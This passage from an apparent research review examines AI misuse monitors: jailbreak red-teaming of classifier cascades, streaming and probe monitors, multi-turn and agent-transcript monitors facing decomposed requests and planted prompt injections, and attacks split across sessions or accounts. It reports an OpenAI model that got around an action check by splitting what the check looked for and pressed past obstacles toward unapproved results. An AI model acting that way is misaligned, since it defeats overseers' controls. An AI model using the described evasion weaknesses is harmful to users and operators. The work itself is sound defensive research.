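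The more worrying errors are among the 945,000 exchanges the probe doesn't escalate, because the second stage never checks them. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful and the probe escalates 98 of them. A second stage that recognises 95% of those would catch 93, and even a perfect one would miss the two that the probe didn't escalate.

### Did the newer systems resist attack better?

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by red-teaming, offering people rewards of up to \$35,000 to try to break the safeguards. Each participant looked for one method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

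| System | Model it protected | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
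| Probe, then text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but the counts are very small. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and testers found two. If the two systems were in fact equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's share of the queries. The chance of finding two or fewer there is

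$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

So luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about one time in four. The same calculation gives about 11% for the two-classifier cascade and 15% for the final system, each against the older one. Pooling the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, lowers the probability to about 4.5%. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but almost no evidence about which of them is best. The evidence is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats queries as independent, while one tester may send thousands of them to develop a single method.

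The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifier. But an attack also has to get past the chat model's own training, and the final system protected the newest model.

The rules also changed for the two cascades. Testers received sample questions with their marking schemes, which should have made attacks easier. Anthropic paid less for methods that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from looking for such methods. It also replaced four of the eight questions. These changes could have raised or lowered the rate.

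Methods that worked on all eight questions are the most dangerous. Testers found four against the older system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade. However, expert testers outside the programme did find such methods for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a count of zero depends partly on who does the testing.

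The evidence on compute use is much firmer. The figures in the table are relative to the older classifiers, so 3.5 does not mean 3.5% of the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would probably be higher for a chat model that uses less compute, since the second-stage classifier would still need the same amount.

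The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older design as rebuilt for these tests. Anthropic's headline figure of an 87% drop instead compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

All the attacks concerned weapons that few users ask about, which makes a very low refusal rate easier to achieve. A classifier for harassment, medicines or self-harm would process many sensitive but acceptable exchanges, and these tests do not measure how often it would be wrong.

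### Deciding when a reply has turned harmful

Other streaming monitors face the same training problem, because a label on a finished reply doesn't show where the harm began. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete replies without addressing this problem. When they ran it after every token, it flagged 98.4% of harmful replies, but only 67.9% of its flags were correct. When they ran it on complete replies, it flagged 92.3% of the harmful ones, and 91.6% of its flags were correct.

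Their solution was to label individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in each reply, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The resulting Streaming Content Monitor gives each token a score $c_j$ and stops the reply at token $i$ when at least $k$ tokens have reached a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}(c_j \ge \theta) \ge k$$

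The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. As $k$ rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. The researchers chose $k = 4$. The count never falls, so four suspicious words scattered through a long answer stop it just as four in a row would. In Anthropic's probe, the earlier words would lose their influence on the moving average.

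On its own test set, the largest monitor had precision and recall of about 97% on harmful replies, and it needed only 18% of a reply's tokens on average. On ToxicChat, a separate benchmark, it caught 42.8% of harmful cases, and fewer than half its flags were correct. The 97% result therefore shows mainly that the monitor had learned one dataset's labels.

The Streaming Content Monitor, Qwen3Guard and SentGuard all receive the request as well as the reply, though people often call these systems output monitors. A monitor that receives the request may still not learn to use it well. In Li, Sheng and colleagues' data, only 160 of 12,837 harmful replies answered a prompt without harmful intent, so the Streaming Content Monitor had little chance to learn about harm that follows an innocent request.

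Monitors also differ in how much computing they need. The largest Streaming Content Monitor took 1.22 milliseconds per token, slightly less than a chat model of the same size took to generate one, so it could run alongside the chat model without slowing the reply. But running a monitor as large as the chat model roughly doubles the computing.

*PGuard* avoids this by reading the chat model's activations, and it takes a middle course on labels by marking segments of text as safe or unsafe. The probe learns from positions near the end of each segment. The versions that keep a running summary detected harmful replies better than the one without, and one of them starts its summary from the whole request. On text requests to a model with 9 billion parameters, *PGuard* reached an average F1 of 0.836, close to the separate Qwen3Guard classifier. Its developers warn that, besides the added computation,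 reading out scores at the wrong moment can stall a whole batch of users' requests.

Developers can also train a monitor to forecast harm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are instead of waiting for a clear violation. It stopped more unsafe replies in time than a comparable monitor trained to find the point where harm begins. Forecasting works well when harmful replies have recognisable openings, but when harmful and harmless replies begin alike, the monitor has to treat both as possibly harmful. Anthropic's weighted loss was meant to prevent this. According to *FreoStream*, monitors block sensitive but harmless text and protect less well against jailbreaks because they lack the later tokens.

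A builder who can accept a short delay has less need to forecast. Yu and colleagues' SentGuard holds each finished sentence in a hidden buffer and checks it while the chat model writes the next one. The user sees only sentences that have passed the check, with a delay of about one sentence.

### Probes on very long inputs

Cunningham and colleagues truncated the exchanges in their probe comparison to at most 20,000 tokens, but some models accept about a million. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well probes work on much longer inputs. Their probes were designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the user's side of the exchange. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts. They then placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code, in inputs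 that could approach a million tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| New probe, highest average in a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
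| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first probe fails because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a text of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, and the rest is code whose tokens each score −2. The average is −1.999, practically the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to outweigh the request.

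The new probe compares the request only with its neighbours. For every window of $w$ tokens, it computes a weighted average, and it keeps the highest one:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its learned importance, and $w$ is 10. Harmless text elsewhere can no longer dilute the request. The risk is now a false alarm, because a longer input has more windows that could look harmful by accident. One design that used the highest single-token score flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

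Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' fast memory. The new design performed about as well without training on long inputs.

The moving-average probe in the table, which flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs, follows an earlier Anthropic method. Anthropic's newer probe also uses a moving average, but it applies the smoothing and a weighted loss during training, so that rate may not apply to it. A builder who wants to use such a probe on long documents would have to test it on that kind of document.

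Kramár and colleagues write that one of their new probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but their main results don't support this. On their overall measure, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, that probe's error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the differences are small and the uncertainty is large. Probes are attractive mostly because their price is more than 10,000 times lower. Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini.

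Google's cascade also works differently from Anthropic's. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and calls a language model only for scores in between:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

This reduces calls to the language model, but the model can't correct false alarms that the first stage is confident about. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap.

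Disguised requests were much harder to catch. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the new probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. The new probe also missed about a quarter of the conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, even though it had the earlier turns in its input and had been trained on such conversations.

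## Following a conversation as it develops

A check that receives a whole conversation can still use it poorly, as Google's probe did when conversations turned malicious gradually. Sequential monitors target such cases by rescoring the whole conversation so far after each new message.

The builder of a sequential monitor has to choose how much conversation history it reads, what it judges, and when a flag counts as timely. Most designs concentrate on the history, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found in tests that the other two choices could make a much bigger difference.

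They define a monitor by its view (the messages it reads), its cadence (the messages after which it runs) and its scoring function. The position of the first flag is then

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}$$

where $C$ is the set of messages after which the monitor runs, $\sigma_t$ is its score there, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Suppose the scores after four messages are 2, 3, 6 and 8 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, the monitor flags the third message, and with a threshold of 7, it flags the fourth. Raising the threshold therefore delays some flags as well as removing others.

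### What the history adds

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed one of the simplest sequential monitors, designed for decomposed requests. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, a small language model reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal, and halts the task when the estimate passes a threshold. When its prompt included worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, the small model beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing unrelated harmless requests among the parts of a decomposed request made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

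Chen and colleagues' test material contained only the user's side of the conversation. The Oxford researchers turned 582 of the harmful task sequences and 583 harmless ones into full agent transcripts. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as email or web search and reading the results. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up the tool results. The researchers made a second version of every harmful transcript, with harmless requests mixed in.

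With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the AUC was 0.904 when it read only the agent's current message and 0.960 when it read the full history. The single-message monitor rated the agent's action, while the full-history monitor rated the overall intent of the tasks. A monitor that read the full history but rated only the current action still reached 0.952, so most of the improvement came from the history. The full-history monitor had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089.

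Chen and colleagues' more elaborate prompts did less well in these tests. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemma gave 10% to 31% of the harmless transcripts the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within the 10% limit that the Oxford researchers had set. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemma write 49 to 80 times as much and raised its AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036. It made Alibaba's Qwen3.6 write 38 to 113 times as much and slightly lowered its AUC. It therefore makes sense to try a plain prompt first.

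Reasoning can also break a monitor without anyone noticing. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 reached its output limit while still thinking and never gave a score, so the software recorded the minimum score and AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. A builder can catch this by counting how many different scores the monitor produces, which fell here from 303 to 10.

Reading the full history costs more as the conversation grows, because the monitor rereads everything each time it runs. In a conversation of 40 messages with 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads one message at a time processes 4,000 tokens in all. One that rereads the history after every message processes

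$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 40) = 82{,}000$$

tokens, about 20 times as many. Storing intermediate results, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, avoids much of the repeated work.

### Combining the messages

One reason to compress the history is to reduce computation. Hu and colleagues, at the security company Zscaler, use a small language model to turn each message separately into a short numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries and can also use individual words from any message. Comparing every token with every other in 24 messages of 256 tokens would take about 38 million comparisons per layer. Processing the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively few.

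The detector's accuracy depends heavily on how the second network combines the summaries. Simply averaging them lowered recall on attacks from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 4.6%. Averaging dilutes a revealing message, as it did in Google's tests on very long inputs. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model, caught 78.3% of the attacks in the same test and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations. That comparison favours the specialised detector because it had trained on nearly 100,000 labelled conversations, many with the same kinds of attack.

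The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages and cuts each to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. An attacker could push the opening of a plan out of view by making the conversation longer. The detector scored each conversation only once, just before the model's final reply, so its results don't show how early it would have raised a flag.

A monitor can also warn the chat model instead of overruling it. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents STREAM, a moderator with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the dialogue and, if it finds signs of an attack, adds a warning to the user's latest message, leaving the chat model to decide how to respond. People labelled every turn of 2,177 attack dialogues for intent and severity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an explanation for each label. The moderator learned from these examples to write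 similar explanations.

| Attack on GPT-4.1 | Succeeded without a moderator | Succeeded with STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, which escalates gradually | 88% | 18% |
| ActorAttack, which hides the aim behind questions about a person | 62% | 14% |
| X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the attack | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 83.3% | 40.7% |

The paper's headline reduction of 51.2% is relative; the average attack success rate fell by 42.6 percentage points. The same small model without the special training left 79.3% of attacks successful, so warnings help only if the moderator can recognise the attack. These figures leave out milder failures, because only the most harmful grade on a ten-point scale counted as a success. The warnings also lowered GPT-4.1's score on a broad knowledge test from 91.3% to 87.2%, although none of the test's questions called for a warning.

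Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, did much better against X-Teaming with a system that needs no training. They prompt a language model to make three separate judgements: how risky the current message is, whether the history shows malicious intent, and whether the previous reply may have helped an attacker. With $R_i$ for the risk of the current message, from 1 to 5, the total is

$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}$$

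where $\Omega_{i-1}$ combines the judgements of the history and the previous reply. The factor in brackets makes the history count most when the current message looks innocent. Suppose $\Omega_{i-1}$ is 2. A message that scores 1 then has a total of 3, and a message that scores 3 has a total of 4. Above 2.0 the chat model answers under safety instructions, and above 3.5 it refuses. The total also receives a penalty if it has not fallen over three turns, so even a steady run of low scores can attract one.

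Attacks on two small open models succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without the system and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with it. Removing the history judgement raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 1.6% to 26.1%, which is good evidence that the history helped. The order of the messages mattered much less, as shuffling them raised the success rate by about half a percentage point, though that test used only 100 harmful instructions.

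THRD's low attack rate depends partly on a drastic rule that makes the system refuse everything else in a conversation after one refusal. The false-alarm test used single requests, so it could not measure how this rule affects long harmless conversations. If each harmless message had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, about 18% of 20-message conversations would trigger the rule. Dropping it raised the attack rate in the Llama test only from 1.6% to 5.2%, an increase that may be worth accepting in a general assistant. The system also took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card, mostly to analyse the conversation history.

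### How more context can hurt

Reading more does not always help. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector called GradSafe, which reads a prompt's effect inside the chat model. The detector adds the reply "Sure" to the user's text and computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the new gradient and a typical harmful one:

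$$S(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The researchers applied this to windows of one or more user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring window. The attacks were the hand-written conversations of MHJ. A three-message window distinguished them from 183 harmless chats that Gemini had written about subjects such as cooking and travel with an AUC of 0.98, but the AUC was 0.76 when the comparison was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

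The threshold failed even more badly. The one that worked best on the synthetic chats flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. The synthetic chats were shorter and tamer, so length explains part of the difference. The researchers also counted some real jailbreak attempts in the WildChat conversations as harmless, which makes the detector look somewhat worse than it is. Even so, a builder who had set the threshold on synthetic chats would have blocked most real conversations.

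On the real conversations, shorter windows did better.

| User messages scored together | AUC on Llama 3.1 8B | AUC on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the Llama results to dilution. In their simplified example, one harmful message produces a gradient that points exactly in the harmful direction, so its cosine with that direction is 1. Two harmless messages add gradients of the same size, at right angles to it and to each other, which lowers the cosine of the combined gradient to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. With six harmless messages, the cosine drops to 0.38, although the harmful message has not changed.

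Dilution can't fully explain these results, because in the Qwen column the full history did best, though barely better than chance. The Llama tests also included 149 successful Crescendo attacks, in which the user's messages stay mild and the harmful text appears in the model's replies, which the detector never reads. On these attacks, single-message windows scored 0.50, which is chance. Three-message windows scored 0.31, meaning the detector tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary chats.

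These results conflict less with the Oxford ones than they appear to, because the methods and the attacks both differ. GradSafe reduces its whole input to one direction and cannot determine how the messages relate. A language model reading a transcript can detect that an email drafted earlier is now being sent to strangers. Many of the MHJ conversations probably contain one message that looks risky on its own, while decomposed requests are designed to avoid such messages. A builder could reasonably use both methods, scoring each message separately for obvious danger and the whole history for hidden plans.

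Language models vary in how well they handle long histories. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of between 2 and 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. A monitor therefore needs to be tested on sessions as long as those it will be used on.

### Judging content or judging actions

The choice of what to judge matters most when the danger comes from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys it as if the user had written it. The user's own request may be harmless, such as asking for a summary of the week's messages.

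For the second half of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues took 947 such cases from AgentDojo, an existing test of agents, and cut each off just after the agent had read the planted instruction. Gemma 4 then wrote up to three endings for each. In two, the agent obeyed the instruction and either finished or abandoned the user's task. In the third, it ignored the instruction and did what the user had asked. This produced 1,881 harmful transcripts and 947 harmless ones.

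| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, decomposed requests | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Full history | Overall intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| User messages and tool results | Chance of a harmful goal (Chen and colleagues' plain prompt) | 0.945 | 0.511 |
| Full history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
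| Quotations picked from the history | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The monitor that performed best on decomposed requests was close to chance on planted instructions. Every transcript in the planted-instruction half contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless transcripts, so checking the text for malicious intent doesn't separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score. Prompting the same model to rate the agent's current action instead solved the problem and lowered performance on decomposed requests by only 0.008.

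The same change helped Chen and colleagues' plain prompt. When the monitor could also read the agent's messages and had to judge its latest action, AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 for Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 for Qwen3.6. Off-the-shelf classifiers scored in between, with Llama Guard 4 at 0.80 on planted instructions and Qwen3Guard at 0.63, probably because their categories cover harmful content but not an agent obeying the wrong person.

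The test is deliberately difficult for content monitors because its harmless transcripts contain planted instructions. Without them, a content monitor would have looked much better. Finding such instructions is useful in itself, but an agent that ignores them has done nothing wrong, and stopping it would only penalize the user.

A monitor that judges actions needs a more capable model, at least for planted instructions. Across one family of Qwen models, AUC on planted instructions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion, while AUC on decomposed requests stayed at 0.90 or above. The question put to the monitor also has to fit the harm. An assistant that tells a despairing user the daily limit for paracetamol is not acting maliciously, so a monitor for such conversations would have to judge whether the reply is safe for this user.

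### When a flag is early, timely or late

AUC and recall give a monitor credit for flagging a harmful transcript anywhere, even after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window in each transcript. It opens at $E$, the agent's first commitment to a harmful action, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the action that carries out the overall goal. A monitor earns credit only if its first flag falls inside:

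$$IC_\theta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E \le t^*(\theta) \le O_{\text{exec}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The interval metric averages this over all harmful transcripts, giving the share of attacks that the monitor flags at the right time. In one example transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user gets an agent to steal passwords from a company's staff and then the company's financial data, mixing in harmless requests.

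| Message | What happens | A first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts looking up the company's staff portal | Early |
| 14 | It drafts an email that tricks staff into giving their passwords | Early |
| 24 | The user tells it to send the email | Early |
| 25 | The agent sets about sending it, and the harm window opens | Timely |
| 32 | It sends the first emails | Timely |
| 44 | It saves the passwords from the replies | Timely |
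| 51 | It logs in as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | It announces that it will send the stolen data to the user's contact | Timely |
| 68 | It sends the data, and the harm window closes | Timely |
| 71 | It reports that the job is done | Late |

The metric measures how closely a flag matches the agent's harmful conduct, not how much harm the flag would prevent. A flag at message 67 gets full credit, even though the agent has already tricked employees and broken into an account by then. A flag at message 24 gets no credit, although it would have prevented both. These scores are more debatable than those at the extremes, since there is almost no evidence to support a flag at message 1 and a flag at message 71 is too late to prevent anything.

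The researchers give no credit for early flags because, in their view, such flags interrupt agents too readily. This concern is fair for ordinary users, but the limit on false positives already addresses part of it. An operator who wants to stop attacks might count the flag at message 24 as a success.

### Why high recall became low timeliness

On decomposed requests, the monitors caught most attacks but flagged few of them inside the window. The table shows the results for Gemma 4. The researchers calculated recall and best-threshold timeliness using the most favourable threshold that flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts. For the last column, they fixed the threshold beforehand on a separate set of harmless transcripts, as someone building a monitor would have to.

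| Monitor | Recall | Timely, best threshold | Timely, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, judging the action | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Full history, judging intent | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| User messages and tool results, plain prompt | 0.944 | 0.136 | 0.026 |
| Full history, judging the action | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.214 |
| Quotations from the history | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.378 |

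Monitors lost credit almost entirely by flagging too early. Late flags occurred in at most 3% of the harmful transcripts for any monitor. The monitor that judges intent runs after the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flags just one message before the window opens. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised its timeliness from 0.166 to 0.410.

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing email or looking for someone's login details, which the labelling rules deliberately leave outside the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened earlier, and one had no basis. Opening the window four messages sooner raised timeliness by 0.14 to 0.27, depending on the monitor.

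The threshold accounts for much of the rest. A low threshold catches more attacks, but it can also flag a conversation too early, on a mildly suspicious message. A higher one can delay the first flag until it falls within the window, but it misses other attacks. The best threshold for recall is therefore usually not the best one for timing.

With the threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor that read only the current message had a higher timeliness score (0.327) than the full-history monitor that judged the same thing (0.260). These scores are averages over 500 random choices of the harmless transcripts used to set the threshold. History probably makes a monitor rate preparatory steps as more suspicious when they would look ordinary alone. On Qwen3.6, however, the full-history monitor did slightly better. The single-message monitor also misses about a fifth of attacks altogether.

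Timing the first flag was much easier with planted instructions. The agent does nothing harmful until it reads the instruction, and then it usually acts at once, so there is little preparation to flag. The window is typically only two messages long, compared with ten for decomposed requests, but the full-history monitor that judges actions still raised its first flag within the window 95% of the time.

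Better labels might help monitors intervene at the right time. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that most training data label an action or a whole task as unsafe but don't mark where the risk first became visible or the last step at which someone could have prevented the harm. If training penalises every decision in a task that ended badly, it also penalises the correct decision to carry on while nothing was wrong. Cunningham and colleagues had to solve a similar problem when they trained a probe on exchanges with harmless openings. *StepSafe* trains its monitor on step-by-step decisions about when to intervene.

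A flag raised early in a conversation rests on limited evidence. *PsychoPass* (2026) tried to predict from the course of a conversation whether an attack would succeed. Its AUC was 0.70 with six turns and 0.67 without the sixth, so most of the signal came early, but it was weak throughout. Frequent judgements also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors looking for flaws in written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.614 when they judged it step by step and 0.637 when they judged it whole. A false alarm at any step counted against the whole text, so the risk of wrongly flagging a text grew with its length.

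### Flags on conversations the model refused

The Oxford researchers tested whether monitors respond to what an agent does or to how a conversation sounds. They made 1,644 altered copies of harmful transcripts, each ending in a refusal. In some copies, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything that counts as harmful. A monitor that responded only to the agent's actions would not flag these.

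The full-history monitor that judges intent flagged between 82% and 99% of the conversations in which the agent refused, on nine of the ten models tested. It scored the refusal itself at 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on most models. If an agent declines because the tasks look like preparation for fraud, the refusal gives a monitor that rates the intent behind those tasks further evidence of bad intent. Often, though, the refusal did not trigger the first flag. On Gemma, 88% of these conversations had already been flagged before the agent refused.

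Monitors that judge actions almost never flagged the refusals themselves. On most models, they still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations because of earlier preparatory steps. These are the same early flags that reduced timeliness. Here they count as false positives, and they put the false positive rate at several times the 10% limit.

Whether flagging a refused conversation is a mistake depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, there is nothing left to stop after a refusal, and the flag wastes a reviewer's time. The flag may be correct if the purpose is to find people who are attempting fraud. A builder who only wants to stop harmful actions can include refused conversations among the harmless examples used to set the threshold.

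### How far to trust the benchmark

The 10% false-positive limit is much looser than most live systems could accept. Anthropic's finished system, for example, refuses 0.05% of traffic. When Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma had no usable threshold. The Oxford monitors could help choose transcripts for human review, but these results don't support letting them block users automatically.

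All the transcripts are synthetic. Gemma wrote the agent's side and the simulated tool results, and on decomposed requests it had access to the attacker's goal while writing. To check whether this had helped the monitors, the researchers rewrote 50 transcripts with the goal hidden, and one monitor's AUC barely changed. That is reassuring about the harmful transcripts, but the harmless ones are also artificial, and GradSafe's results show how much a detector's performance can drop on real conversations.

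Language models also labelled the message where the harm window opens in decomposed requests. Claude Opus 5 labelled every transcript, and GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of them. The two models chose the same message in 27 of the 40 and disagreed mainly on whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the timing results exclude those. The typical window is only ten messages long, so an uncertainty of a few messages about where it opens matters.

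Finally, nobody in the benchmark is trying to evade the monitor. In a small side experiment, Gemma reworded transcripts that a monitor had caught, using the monitor's own explanations as feedback, and got at most 5 of 40 past it. An attacker in a live conversation could also choose different steps, which Gemma could not do because the agent had already acted. The researchers cite a separate benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent itself is the attacker. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor never caught 20 of that benchmark's 40 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

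### Agents that work for hours or days

The same difficulty arises without an attacker when the agent itself goes too far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it kept looking for ways around obstacles where earlier models had stopped and reported back. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result nobody would have approved. In one case, it got past a check on individual actions by splitting up what the check was meant to detect, much as a user might split up a request.

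OpenAI suspended access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far on a task. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or the company. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A false alarm therefore delays the task rather than ending it, so the company can accept more false alarms than it could with an automatic block.

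To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. It gives no hit or false-alarm rates, and the model did not always attempt the same thing on the second run. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

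## Linking separate conversations and accounts

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message still has no information from the user's earlier chats. It will therefore miss a harmful task that someone splits between chats or accounts, and it can't connect a message of despair on Monday with a question about paracetamol in a new chat on Tuesday.

When an attacker uses several accounts, the names differ but the requests serve one goal, so a monitor has to link them by content. To recognize distress, the monitor has to link conversations by person. Someone might write "I don't see the point in going on" in one conversation and ask about a daily dose in another. These messages have little in common as text, so a system that grouped similar messages would put each of them with messages from thousands of strangers.

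### What a new chat hides

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much attackers gain by splitting a harmful task across sessions. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks all in one prompt, one per turn in a single conversation, or one per new session. The attacks obtained at least half of what the finished product required 18.7%, 26% and 37.4% of the time, respectively. The models also refused less often when the parts arrived in separate sessions. Splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two tasks are too few to show how the averages would change for other harms.

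Starting a new chat also lets a user try again after a refusal. *The Violation State* (2026) reports on more than 30 ChatGPT sessions that each triggered a copyright violation. Every new session began with the same safety behaviour, with no account warning or extra scrutiny. This protects accounts from mistaken flags, as the paper points out, but it also gives users unlimited attempts. The paper appeared before OpenAI introduced its safety summaries, and its tests may have been too short to detect an account-level check that works over a longer period.

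Banning an account achieves little if the company doesn't recognise the person who comes back. The broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI detected and banned a person's account in June 2025, eight months before that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had announced the attacker's name, according to the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026).

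### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues designed their stateful monitor to find related requests without knowing who sent them. To test it, they built an attack in which a coordinating program divides a harmful cybersecurity task among agents in separate accounts, so that each agent's work looks like routine engineering. In a preliminary test at modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

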